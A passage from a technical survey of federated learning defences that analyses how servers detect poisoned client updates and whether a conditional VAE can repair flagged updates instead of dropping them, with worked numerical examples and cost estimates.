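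FL-CLEANER instead looks for a gap between honest and malicious errors. The server sorts the errors, accepts the client with the lowest, and keeps accepting the next client until the step to the next error is larger than

$$\delta = \lambda\,\bigl(\max_k e_k - \min_k e_k\bigr),$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$ in the experiments. It flags everyone beyond that gap. If there is no gap of this size, it accepts all clients, which explains the low number of false positives in rounds without an attack.

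Attackers can influence both rules because both depend on the largest error in the round. Suppose 95 honest clients have errors of 1, four attackers have errors of 5, and a fifth attacker deliberately sends an update with an error of 1,000. The mean threshold is then 11.15, and FL-CLEANER's $\delta$ rises to about 300. Both rules flag only the fifth attacker and accept the other four.

A threshold based only on trusted updates avoids this problem. Huang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, a thesis from York University in Toronto, uses

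$$\tau = \mu + 2\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors among updates that the server already believes to be clean. An extreme update from an attacker has no effect on this threshold unless it is part of the trusted set.

### Where trusted updates come from

The server cannot inspect clients' data, so there must be another reason to trust its training examples. Designers have relied on five such reasons, each of which requires a different assumption.

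**Simulation on public data.** The server can train models itself on public data and record how they change. Li and colleagues assume that a suitable public dataset exists, arguing that designers need one anyway to choose the network's architecture. In most of their tests, FedCAM needs only 100 images and FL-CLEANER only 250. This approach assumes that the public data resembles the clients' data. Both methods take their images from the test set of the benchmark on which the clients train, so their experiments automatically meet this assumption. But a real server may have no examples of a rare disease or an unusual style of handwriting.

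Repair requires more varied simulated updates than detection does. Li and colleagues train on the updates of a single central model, which they call unbiased because it learns from all kinds of data at once. These updates do not show how clients differ. A generative model trained only on them would tend to produce average replacements, which have little advantage over dropping the suspicious updates. To prepare a model for repair, the server would have to simulate many clients with different data, as Tsai and colleagues did in their experiments.

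FREPD assumes that its first five rounds contain no attackers, reasoning that criminals need time to compromise devices. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, make the same assumption for what they call the "Safe Round" phase. In each round of this phase, GShield's server compares the last-layer gradients of all clients by cosine similarity, divides the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as benign. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in the benign cluster. After the phase ends, it accepts only clients whose scores are close enough to that mean.

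Sameera and colleagues tested GShield against label flipping with safe phases of 5, 10 and 15 rounds. Malicious clients joined only after the safe phase, so the experiments do not show what happens if some are present during it. This would occur if an attacker registered false clients at the start.

GShield worked well under these conditions. It was tested on CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds. The final model still recognised 76.8% of examples from the attacked class, compared with less than 1% for the other defences. A longer safe phase did not help in this setting. The figure was 75.2% after ten safe rounds and 62.3% after fifteen.

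Early updates also go out of date, which makes them less useful for repair. Ben Ghali and colleagues found that activation maps vary a lot at the start of training and continue to drift later, so they discard the first ten passes over the data when they train their CVAE. Updates are likely to change in a similar way, so a generative model trained only on the first five rounds would produce replacements suited to a barely trained global model.

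**Known benign clients.** *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the server knows for certain that at least two particular clients are honest. This is plausible if, for example, the organisation running the server also owns some of the participating hospitals. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most. It then uses the distance between two known clients' updates to decide how close updates must be to belong to the same cluster.

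EnCAgg also contains a generative model, but uses it to reduce false positives. Updates from honest clients with unusual data often lie just outside the benign cluster. The generator produces artificial points around the cluster's edge, and when the server repeats the clustering, these points can connect the honest outliers to the cluster. Zhang and colleagues discard the artificial points before averaging, so the outliers' own updates enter the global model.

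Updates from known clients are the most reliable training examples, but they lack variety. Five known clients produce 250 updates in 50 rounds, all based on the same five datasets. A generative model can learn from these how honest updates change during training, but not what updates from clients with different data look like.

Huang's method uses no outside information. It trains one VAE on all updates, honest and malicious, and the server keeps the 50% with the lowest reconstruction errors. A second VAE trains on this half and does the detection. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the first VAE reconstructs poisoned updates less accurately than honest ones, even though it trained on both.

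Huang tested the method on MNIST with 100 clients, most of which had only two kinds of digit. When 20% of clients flipped the signs of their updates, the detector caught about 90% of the attackers (recall 0.903), and about 92% of the clients it flagged were malicious (precision 0.922). The thesis's figures are not entirely consistent. This recall and precision imply that the detector classified 96.5% of clients correctly, but the thesis gives 93.8%. Elsewhere in the thesis, a score that should lie between precision and recall is lower than both.

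Keeping the half with the lowest errors also understates how much honest clients vary. If honest errors were normally distributed and nobody attacked, the threshold $\mu + 2\sigma$, calculated from that half, would flag about 34% of honest clients. Huang's precision figures imply far fewer false positives in rounds with attackers, but the thesis gives no detection results for attack-free rounds.

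**Past accepted updates.** The server can also save the updates that its detector accepts and train on those, as FPD does. This requires no public data or known clients, and the examples stay current as the global model changes. However, this approach assumes that the detector rarely misses attackers and that its false positives do not always affect the same clients.

### Fifty rounds of sorting

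A numerical example illustrates the effect of this last assumption. Suppose 100 clients take part in every round and 20 of them are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious updates and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 22 updates (18 malicious and 4 honest) and accepts the other 78 (2 malicious and 76 honest).

The same detector gives very different mixtures when the number of attackers changes:

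| Malicious clients | Malicious, flagged | Honest, flagged | Honest, accepted | Malicious, accepted | Poisoned share of accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 36 | 3 | 57 | 4 | 6.6% |

When there are no attackers, every update the server replaces is honest. With 40 attackers, the server replaces 39 updates and has fewer, more contaminated examples for learning how to replace them.

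If the server with 20 attackers saves all accepted updates for 50 rounds, its training pool grows to 3,900 updates, of which 100 are poisoned. The poisoned share stays at 2.6%. Keeping only the last ten rounds would reduce the pool to 780 updates, 20 of them poisoned, without changing that share. Old mistakes would disappear, but the detector would keep admitting new ones at the same rate.

What the generative model learns depends on whether the detector makes its mistakes at random. If it does, an honest client is flagged in two or three of the 50 rounds on average, and its other updates, more than 45 of them, enter the pool and help the model repair the flagged ones. Each attacker gets an update past the detector five times on average, and only about one attacker in 200 never does.

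On non-IID data, the detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because the same clients look unusual in every round. In the extreme case, the detector flags the same four honest clients in each of 50 rounds. The pool contains no updates from them, so the generative model has to repair a kind of update it was not trained on. If the same two attackers pass every time with the same backdoor, the pool contains 100 examples of one consistent harmful pattern, which is easier to learn than 100 unrelated errors. Attackers can also contaminate the pool deliberately.

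The server can make the pool cleaner by setting a stricter limit for learning than for averaging. For example, it could include all 78 accepted updates in the average but train the generative model only on the 50 with the lowest errors. This would probably exclude the two poisoned updates, whose errors are likely to be higher than most. It would also exclude more updates from honest clients with unusual data, so the model would be less able to repair those clients' updates.

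### Why repair has most to offer the honest clients

The 22 flagged updates vary widely in how much useful information they give the server. A flagged update from an honest client is already correct, so anything the replacement preserves from it is correct too. An attacker's update may contain little or nothing about the attacker's clean data, so for the 18 attackers, the server may have to use other clients' updates to estimate what they would have sent honestly. The safest estimate is often close to the average.

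The formula from the first section shows how much is at stake. Suppose the attackers' clean data is typical, so that their honest counterparts average out to the accepted mean $a$, and let $u$ be the mean update of the four flagged honest clients. Dropping all 22 updates misses the ideal average by

$$\frac{22}{100}\left(a - \frac{18a + 4u}{22}\right) = 0.04\,(a-u).$$

The entire loss comes from the four honest clients. Perfect guesses for the attackers would not reduce it, because those guesses would equal the accepted mean. This calculation ignores the two poisoned updates that the detector missed. They remain in $a$, and filling the flagged places with copies of $a$ would not dilute them.

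Repair therefore helps less when the detector has fewer false positives. FL-CLEANER had no false positives under attack. If that result also held on harder data, repair could help only when the attackers' own clean data was unusual, and the server would have little evidence of what that data was.

The server also does not know which four of the 22 flagged updates are honest. Suppose the generative model moves every flagged update halfway to the accepted mean. This recovers half of what the honest clients would have contributed, reducing their part of the error from $0.04\,(a-u)$ to $0.02\,(a-u)$. It also keeps half of each malicious update's difference from the mean, which adds $0.09\,(p-a)$ to the average, where $p$ is the mean of the 18 malicious updates. The added error is larger than the recovered contribution unless the malicious updates lie much closer to the mean than the honest outliers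 do. To be useful, the generative model has to remove more of what is unusual in the malicious updates than in the honest ones, even though the detector flagged both.

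## Training the conditional model and what it costs the server

Once the server has a pool of updates it trusts, it can train the CVAE on them. Tsai and colleagues only outline this stage and give no formula or training schedule. The standard CVAE supplies most of the missing details, although their system may differ from it in some respects.

### The loss function

Let $x$ be a training example, either a whole update or a piece of one, and let $c$ be its condition. The encoder reads both and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the $d$ numbers in the latent code. Training draws a code $z$ from the normal distribution with these values, and the decoder $D$ turns $z$ and $c$ into a rebuilt example $\hat x$:

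$$z = \mu(x,c) + \sigma(x,c)\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,I), \qquad \hat x = D(z,c).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a vector of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ affects the output.

The loss for one example is

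$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \beta\cdot\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\ln\sigma_j^2-1\right).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum, including the factor ½, is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the standard normal distribution $N(0,I)$. It is zero only when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1, in which case the code contains no information about $x$. The KL weight $\beta$ therefore determines how strongly training penalizes storing information in the code.

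### Training step by step

The server trains the network as follows:

1. It takes the trusted updates from the pool and records the condition of each, such as the round number. It sets all the updates of a few clients aside for validation.
2. It rescales the values so that layers with large changes do not dominate the error, and stores the scaling factors so that it can reverse this step later.
3. If whole updates are too long, it cuts each one into segments and adds the segment's position to the condition.
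4. It passes a mini-batch, a small group of examples, through the encoder, draws an $\varepsilon$ for each example and decodes the results.
5. It averages the loss over the mini-batch and adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder slightly to reduce it.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the loss on the validation clients stops falling.

The server must hold out all updates from some clients for validation, because segments of one update resemble each other, as do successive updates from one client. If it held out random segments instead, a network that had memorised its training updates could still score well.

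### How much the latent code keeps

With a small KL weight, the code can store a lot of detail, so the network rebuilds its input closely, including any poison the code can represent. Raising the weight reduces how much the code stores and moves the outputs towards the average training example.

A simplified CVAE whose encoder and decoder are linear makes this effect exact. Take one of the main directions in which the training examples differ from the mean for their condition, and let $s^2$ be their variance along it. Minimising the expected loss gives a network that reproduces the fraction

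$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\beta}{2s^2}\right)$$

of any deviation in that direction. Directions with a variance of $\beta/2$ or less disappear completely.

The network removes the contributions of clients with unusual data first. Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that holding a rare class shifts a client's update by 3 units in some direction. If 20% of the clients in the pool hold the class, the variance in that direction is $0.2\times0.8\times9=1.44$, and the network keeps 65% of their deviation from the mean. If only 5% hold it, the variance is 0.43 and the network keeps none. The network also removes a poisoned direction that is rare in the pool, as the defence intends, but the loss function cannot distinguish it from a direction produced by a rare class.

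In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder gives every input the same standard normal distribution, and the decoder ignores the code and uses only the condition. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then the mean of the training examples that share that condition. If the condition is the round number, the replacement is close to that round's mean accepted update, so repair has the same effect as dropping the suspicious update.

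The scale of the data can accidentally cause collapse. Tsai and colleagues use the mean squared error, which divides the squared error by the number of values in the example. For a segment of 1,120 values, this is equivalent to using the summed squared error and multiplying the KL weight by 1,120. With a nominal weight of 1, the linear model then retains a direction only if its variance is above 560. If the server has scaled every value to variance 1, the segment's total variance is 1,120, so a single direction would need to account for more than half of the total. If the server has not scaled the values and they typically vary by about 0.001, the total variance is only about 0.001 and the model retains no directions. Tsai and colleagues report neither the KL weight nor the scaling.

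Collapse is easy to detect because the KL term falls almost to zero and different updates with the same condition produce nearly the same output. Designers usually respond by lowering the weight on the KL term, or by starting it at zero and raising it gradually so that the decoder first learns to use the code.

### Choosing the condition

Because client updates come without labels, the designer has to find another condition. The main candidates are:

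| Condition | What it could add | What the server knows |
|---|---|---|
| Round number | How updates change during training | Always known, but every new round lies outside the training range |
| Layer or segment position | Which part of the network to produce | Always known |
| Client identity | How one client's updates usually differ from another's | The account, but not who controls it |
| Label mix | Which classes the client's data contains | Nothing, unless clients report it or the server estimates it |

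A single CVAE that handles segments from the whole network needs each segment's position, because the first and last layers change in different ways. How the position is encoded may matter less. *Scaling Up Parameter Generation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes recurrent diffusion (RPG), which generates complete trained networks in segments. The paper compares two ways to encode position: numbering the segments from front to back, and specifying each segment's layer and its place within that layer. Average accuracy was 75.3% with both.

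Conditioning the CVAE on client identity could help with an honest client that the detector flags only occasionally, because the pool would contain its other updates. It would not help with a new client, and on a network of phones many clients may take part only once or twice. It could do harm if the client is an attacker, because the attacker's only updates in the pool would be those the detector missed, and the CVAE would learn them as that client's normal behaviour.

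In *pFedGPA*, a method that gives each client its own model, Lai, Li and colleagues (2024) considered a related idea in which the server learns a vector describing each client. They rejected it because new clients would need new vectors and keeping the vectors consistent becomes harder as the network grows.

The label mix is the most informative candidate, since class proportions are a major reason why honest updates differ. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a generator can use this kind of information. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups in all 1,022 possible ways and trained networks to tell the groups apart. A ten-digit code identified each class's group. They trained RPG on 1,002 of these tasks and gave it only the codes for the other 20.

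On the new tasks, the generated networks averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 97% for networks trained normally. Always choosing the larger group would average 61%, so the code clearly influenced the output. However, the experiment used finished networks with exact codes. A federated server would have to either ask clients for their class proportions, which attackers can falsify and hospitals may want to keep private, or estimate the proportions from the updates, which attackers also control.

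Round number and position are therefore the safest conditions, but they are the same for every client in a round. If the model uses only these conditions, the replacement can get client-specific information only from the latent code of the client's flagged update.

### Why a trained model goes out of date

At the start of training, the global model performs poorly for every client, so clients send large updates that point in broadly similar directions. As the model improves, the shared part of the updates shrinks. The rest is mostly differences between clients, because each client still pulls the model towards its own data.

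An example with one parameter shows both changes. The best value is 9 for client A and 11 for client B. In every round, each client moves the parameter a tenth of the way from its current value to that client's best value, and the server averages the two updates.

| Round | Global value | Update from A | Update from B | A minus the mean | B minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
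| 10 | 6.51 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 9.95 | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

By round 50, the updates are about a tenth of their original size, and A's update has changed sign. The first few rounds contain only large positive values. If a CVAE trained only on those rounds returned such a value to replace A's update in round 50, the replacement would be about ten times too large and have the wrong sign.

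The last two columns suggest that the server can partly fix this by subtracting the round's mean accepted update from every example before training and adding the current mean back when it generates a replacement. The CVAE then has to learn only how clients differ from the mean, and in this example those differences never change. In a real network they do change, because the effect of one parameter depends on the values of the others, but they probably change more slowly than the updates themselves. Dividing each update by the typical length of the round's updates would correct only its size.

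There are no direct measurements of how quickly such a model becomes outdated, and Tsai and colleagues do not mention retraining. The closest evidence comes from Zafar and colleagues, whose server retrains its generator of synthetic test images every round to keep up with the global model. The generator needed the most training steps in the early rounds and fewer as the global model settled. On non-IID data, the number of steps started higher and fell more slowly. If a CVAE behaves similarly, it will need frequent retraining at first and less later, and this need will fall most slowly where clients' data differ most.

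The server can also decide when to retrain by monitoring the reconstruction error. It would divide the error on each newly accepted update by that update's squared length, so that shrinking updates do not hide a decline in quality. It could retrain whenever the median of this ratio rises, say, 20% above its value after the last training. The median is safer than the mean because a few extreme updates cannot move it far.

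Each time the server retrains the CVAE, it must choose which rounds of data to use. Recent rounds match the current model better, but a short window contains fewer examples and may leave out rare clients. Lai and colleagues use the last 20 of 200 or 300 rounds. The server must also decide whether to include the round it is about to repair. Training while clients prepare their next updates causes no delay, but the CVAE then lags one round behind. Including the current round's accepted updates removes the lag, but everyone has to wait for the training to finish.

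### Cutting updates into segments

A network that takes in a complete ResNet-18 update would be very large. The following figures are illustrative and count only the largest layers. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters when it classifies ten classes. Suppose that the encoder and the decoder each have one hidden layer of 256 units. The encoder needs a weight between every input and every hidden unit, and the decoder needs as many to produce its output:

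$$2\times 11{,}200{,}000\times 256 \approx 5.7\text{ billion weights}.$$

The network's weights take up about 23 gigabytes in 32-bit form. Adam, a common training algorithm, also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to about 92 gigabytes. This is more than an 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics processor (GPU) can hold. A network of this size could also memorise a few thousand training updates.

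Tsai and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing each update into $n$ parts, which they use as mini-batches. The CVAE processes one part at a time and uses the same weights for all of them. With 10,000 segments of 1,120 values, the count falls to

$$2\times 1{,}120\times 256 \approx 0.57\text{ million weights},$$

or about 2.3 megabytes. Tsai and colleagues do not give the number of segments they used.

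They add that more segments speed up training because the server can process more of them in parallel. Segmentation saves memory but does not reduce the arithmetic for each update. The small network has a ten-thousandth of the weights but has to run 10,000 times, so one pass still takes about 5.7 billion multiplications.

Segmentation also leaves the size of the training pool unchanged. A ResNet-18 update takes up 44.8 megabytes, so saving the updates of 50 clients over 100 rounds requires

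$$50\times100\times 44.8\text{ MB} = 224\text{ GB}.$$

This fits on an ordinary disk but not in the memory of most GPUs. Storing 16-bit numbers would halve it, and keeping only the last ten rounds would reduce it to about 22 gigabytes.

### What separate segments lose

A CVAE that handles each segment on its own cannot learn how the segments of one update depend on each other. Suppose honest updates have two segments, each summarised by one number, and are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with equal probability. A generator that draws a separate random code for each segment still makes each segment 1 half the time and −1 half the time, as it should, but half of its outputs are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which no honest client would send.

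Work on generating complete networks suggests that such mismatches can be serious. Wang and colleagues trained two small vision transformers (a type of image-recognition network) on CIFAR-10 to accuracies of 90.4% and 89.6%. When they swapped half the layers between the two, accuracy fell to 45.8%. RPG uses a recurrent network to carry information from each segment to the next. Without this connection, the networks it generated performed no better than chance.

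Segment length also affected the results. Wang and colleagues generated a vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters for ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes. It scored 0.3% with segments of 1,024 values, close to the 1,120 in the illustration above, and 75.3% with segments of 8,192 values, about as well as the original. A larger transformer with 86.6 million parameters scored 45.3% at that length and needed segments of 16,384 values to reach 84.4%. Longer segments may not account for all of the improvement, because RPG's recurrent network also grows with segment length.

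Client updates should be easier to generate than finished networks. Separately trained networks can store the same features in a different order, so combining their layers can mix up unrelated features. Clients in one round all start from the same global model, which largely prevents this. RPG also starts from random noise, whereas a CVAE can encode the segments of the flagged update, which already belong together. A replacement is only one of many vectors in the average, so a mismatch does less damage than it would in a network used on its own. These differences make complete failure less likely, but they do not show how much segmentation reduces accuracy, and Tsai and colleagues do not compare segment lengths.

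A designer can restore some of the dependence between an update's segments by giving them a shared code, computed from their individual codes. This adds little to the size of the CVAE. A recurrent network as large as RPG's would add far more, since RPG uses about 1.1 billion parameters of its own to generate a ResNet-18. That is about a fifth of the 5.7 billion weights needed without segmentation, but roughly 1,900 times as many as in the segmented CVAE.

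### Other ways to make the input smaller

FPD's autoencoder processes only the last layers, and Lai and colleagues generate only the last two layers of their larger client networks. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, so a server that generates only that layer needs another source for more than 99.9% of the parameters in each replacement. Keeping the flagged client's values leaves any poison in the earlier layers, while using the mean of the accepted updates gives those layers no benefit over dropping the flagged update.

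The detector by Li and colleagues uses a random sample of weights, which is useful for sorting updates but provides no values for the weights outside the sample. A short description that is good enough for detection may be too crude for repair. Li and colleagues found that the differences caused by honest clients' local data were small compared with attackers' changes. This helps detection, but repair has to preserve those small differences.

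Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training updates vary most and describes each whole update by a short list of coordinates along them. Every direction covers all 11.2 million parameters, so a generator that works with these coordinates retains dependencies between distant layers. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) uses PCA to generate complete networks with flow matching. PCA made its generator small enough to train on ResNet-18 weights with a single GPU, and the generated networks averaged 93.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.45% for the originals.

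PCA also cut training time for ResNet-20, a smaller network that fits without it, from 11.25 minutes to 1.23 minutes. The accuracy of the generated networks rose slightly, from 75.1% to 76.0%. However, when Gupta and colleagues shrank the generator itself by narrowing its hidden layers from 512 units to 128, the average accuracy of the generated ResNet-18s fell from 93.5% to 58.0%, and accuracy varied greatly between individual networks.

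For the CVAE in the illustration, the options compare as follows:

| Input | Values per example | Weights in the largest layers | What the CVAE cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 11.2 million | 5.7 billion | – |
| 10,000 segments | 1,120 | 0.57 million | Dependence between segments |
| Last layer | 5,130 | 2.6 million | All earlier layers |
| 100 PCA coordinates | 100 | 0.05 million | Anything outside the 100 directions |

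The PCA row does not include the storage for the PCA directions, which take up another 4.5 gigabytes. The server also has to recompute these directions when updates change. Like a large KL weight, they can miss a rare client.

ResNet-18 poses a further problem for all of these options because it uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network with stored means and variances. Gupta and colleagues found that their generated ResNet-18s scored 10%, no better than guessing, until they recalculated these statistics from real images. A federated server may have no suitable images, but it could leave the roughly 9,600 stored statistics out of the CVAE and use the accepted clients' averages instead. Tsai and colleagues also use ResNet-18 but do not explain how they handle these statistics.

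### Heavier generators and reported times

Diffusion models are a more powerful alternative to the CVAE. During training, the server adds noise to its examples and teaches a network to remove it step by step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new example. pFedGPA applies this method to client model parameters after an autoencoder has compressed them. It is designed to give each client a model suited to that client's data, and its experiments include no attackers.

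Lai and colleagues use a method they call parameter inversion to keep what is specific to a client. The server adds noise to the client's uploaded parameters in many steps and records it. The server then runs the denoising process with the recorded noise instead of new random noise, so the output depends on both the original upload and the patterns learned from all clients. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the generated models from 68.9% to 76.3% before any further training by the clients. Inversion also made generation more reliable. About three of 20 generated models scored below 60% without inversion, while Lai and colleagues report one failure in 40 with inversion.

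The same property would be risky in a repair defence, because the noise recorded from a poisoned upload may preserve the poison along with the client's benign features.

The benefit over simpler methods is also uncertain. In their main comparison, with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues report a final accuracy of 78.5% for pFedGPA and 76.5% for federated averaging followed by local training. In their test of parameter inversion, which appears to use the same setting, pFedGPA reaches a final accuracy of only 75.7%.

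Training the diffusion model took about an hour on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this is much longer than the time between rounds. The whole federated process took four hours for 200 or 300 rounds, so a round lasted 72 seconds at most. An hour of training therefore spans at least 50 rounds, during which the global model may change considerably. Their experiments avoid this problem because the server generates new parameters only in the final round.

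Few papers report times that help to estimate the cost of repair, and those that do generate whole sets of parameters instead of updates:

| Work | What the server or researcher trains | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | CVAE on segments of ResNet-18 updates | No times |
| Zafar and colleagues | Generator of synthetic test images | Number of training steps per round |
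| Lai and colleagues | Diffusion model on client parameters | About 1 hour on one RTX 4090 |
| Wang and colleagues | RPG on a 5.7-million-parameter transformer | 4.1 or 6.2 hours, in two tables that appear to describe the same setup; 27.8 GB of memory |
| Gupta and colleagues | Flow matching on ResNet-20 | 11.25 minutes, or 1.23 minutes with PCA |

Only Lai et al. report timing for a model that a federated server trains on its clients' parameters. Wang et al. and Gupta et al. each train a generator once on a fixed collection of networks, but a server that repairs updates would have to retrain its generator as the updates change.

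A segmented CVAE should need much less computation than a diffusion model. Training on an update takes roughly three times as many operations as running it through the network once, so one pass over the pool of 780 updates from the previous section's ten-round example requires about 27 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would need just under three seconds. Training from scratch with 100 passes would take four to five minutes, and continuing from the previous round's weights with five passes would take about 13 seconds. These estimates exclude data transfer time. The pool takes up 35 gigabytes, and reading it from a disk at five gigabytes per second takes seven seconds per pass, longer than the calculations, so the server should keep the pool in main memory.

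## Generating the replacement and what information it keeps

Once trained, the server's CVAE can generate replacements in several ways, which differ in how much they keep from the flagged update. Whatever is kept can include poison as well as honest information. Tsai and colleagues write that their CVAE "reconstructs benign equivalents of malicious updates", which suggests that it takes the malicious update as input, but they do not describe the procedure.

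### Encoding and decoding the flagged update

The most direct method processes the flagged update like a training example. The server scales the update, cuts it into segments if necessary, and runs each segment through the encoder with its condition. It then decodes the result, reverses the scaling and joins the segments. The server can use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the code, instead of drawing a random code as in training, so that the same update always gives the same result.

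Wan and colleagues rebuild high-error updates this way, but their autoencoder has no condition or random code. Li and colleagues run the same calculation in their detector but use only the reconstruction error.

### Sampling a new code

The server can also ignore the flagged update's contents. It draws a code from the prior $N(0,I)$, the standard normal distribution that the KL penalty keeps all codes close to, and decodes it with the condition. Poison in the flagged update then cannot reach the replacement, but poison in the training pool still can.

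This method also discards everything specific to the client. If the condition is only the round number, a well-trained decoder returns a random but plausible update for that round, and the expected value of such updates is roughly the accepted mean $a$. On average, sampling therefore gives the same result as dropping the flagged updates, but it adds noise. If single updates vary with standard deviation $s$ in some direction, $m$ independent samples add noise with standard deviation $s\sqrt{m}/n$ to the average. With 22 flagged updates out of 100, that is about 5% of $s$, which does little harm, but the samples add no information. The server could reduce the noise by averaging many samples, but the result would be approximately the accepted mean, which it can calculate without the decoder.

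Sampling a replacement update can do better than dropping the suspicious one only if the condition given to the model describes the individual client, for example through its label mix. Encoding the suspicious update has the same limitation after posterior collapse, because the decoder then makes no use of the code.

### Blending the original with its reconstruction

A third method mixes the original update $g$ with its rebuilt version $\hat g$:

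$$r = (1-\lambda)\,g + \lambda\,\hat g, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

*FEDOAED* (Howlader, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula on the clients to reduce two problems unrelated to attacks. The first is client drift, the tendency of local models to move towards their own data during long local training. The second is the random variation that arises when few clients take part in a round. During training, each client regularly saves the difference between its current model and the global model. It trains a small autoencoder on these snapshots, passes its final update through the autoencoder, and sends the server a blend of the original update and the output.

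Howlader and colleagues tested the method with 500 clients on Fashion-MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10, with five clients taking part in each round. They report better accuracy than six other methods, including federated averaging, but they ran those methods only once, with default settings. They also don't give the value of $\lambda$, describing the rebuilt share only as "a small proportion".

It is also unclear how much memory and computation the autoencoder needs. The paper describes it as lightweight, but by default its first hidden layer has 512 units, each connected to every parameter in the update. For the ResNet-18 used on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's first and last layers together would need about 11.5 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as ResNet-18 has. The experiments probably used a smaller version.

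A repair defence would have to change this method, because an autoencoder trained on one client's snapshots would learn that client's poison, and a malicious client could skip the step. The server would have to do the blending itself, using a network trained on other clients' updates. It would also need a large $\lambda$, because the blend keeps a share $1-\lambda$ of everything the network removes, so $\lambda=0.1$ would put back 90% of the removed poison.

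### Choosing the replacement's length and weight

Attackers can send very long vectors, and an autoencoder may return a long vector when given one. Wan and colleagues prevent this by scaling every vector to length 1, which limits the influence of any single malicious update but also gives short honest updates more influence. To preserve the normal size of updates, a server has to choose a length for each replacement. The median length of the accepted updates is safer than the length of the flagged update, which the attacker controls.

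The server should use that median only to shorten replacements, because lengthening them distorts the average. Suppose every honest update has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3 at right angles to it, for a total length of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. If the individual parts cancel out in the average, the accepted mean has length 1. If a decoder returns this mean, stretching it to the typical length of 3.16 makes its shared part 3.16 times too long. With two such replacements among ten updates, the shared part of the average would be $(8\times1+2\times3.16)/10=1.43$, which is 43% too large.

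Attackers could also exploit the weight given to a replacement. McMahan and colleagues weight clients by the size of their datasets, but Wan and colleagues point out that clients can report any size, and describe an attack in which malicious clients train on little data but claim to have a lot. If the server weighted replacements by reported size, an attacker could make its replacement dominate the average. The server can avoid this by using equal weights or by giving each replacement the median weight of the accepted updates.

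### When repair is better than dropping

The comparison with dropping is a derivation from the averaging formulas in the first section, so it holds for any method of generating replacements. With equal weights, the repaired average minus the average after dropping is

$$\frac{(n-m)\,a+m\,\bar r}{n}-a=\frac{m}{n}\,(\bar r-a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean replacement. If the decoder returns the accepted mean, the difference is zero and the two methods are identical. From the same formulas, dropping misses the ideal average by $\frac{m}{n}\lVert a-\bar h\rVert$ and repair by $\frac{m}{n}\lVert\bar r-\bar h\rVert$, so repair is better only if $\bar r$ is closer than $a$ to the mean honest counterpart $\bar h$. The mean replacement does not have to look realistic, and a perfectly realistic update from the wrong kind of client can make the average worse.

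Suppose ten clients take part and the server flags two. The accepted mean is (1.0, 0.2), and the two honest counterparts average (0.4, 1.0), so the ideal average is (0.88, 0.36). The results for different mean replacements are:

| Server's action | Mean replacement | Resulting average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | none | (1.00, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| Repair, returning the accepted mean | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.00, 0.20) | 0.20 |
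| Repair, halfway to the honest counterparts | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.94, 0.28) | 0.10 |
| Repair, twice as far as it should go | (−0.2, 1.8) | (0.76, 0.52) | 0.20 |
| Repair, steered by an attacker | (1.4, −0.8) | (1.08, 0.00) | 0.41 |

Replacement can reduce the error by at most 0.20, which is all the error that dropping leaves. It can increase the error by more than that, because the formula doesn't limit how far a bad replacement can be from the honest counterparts.

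If the replacements may be inaccurate, the server can move their mean $\bar r$ part of the way back to the accepted mean $a$, using $a+\theta(\bar r-a)$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Giving the replacements less weight in the average has the same effect. Setting $\theta=0$ is equivalent to dropping the suspicious updates, and $\theta=1$ is full repair. For example, a mean replacement of (1.4, 1.0) has the correct second parameter but the wrong first one. Its error is 0.20 at $\theta=1$, no better than dropping, but 0.18 at $\theta=0.5$.

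A small enough $\theta$ improves on dropping the suspicious updates whenever the angle between $\bar r-a$ and $\bar h-a$ is less than 90 degrees. But the server does not know $\bar h$, so it cannot measure this angle or calculate the best $\theta$ from the updates alone.

Repair has another small advantage when the detector misses an attacker. Dropping $m$ flagged updates out of $n$ raises the weight of each remaining update to $1/(n-m)$, while repairing them keeps it at $1/n$. With 22 of 100 updates flagged, repair reduces the weight of a missed malicious update from 1.28% to 1%. This helps only if the replacements do not repeat the poison.

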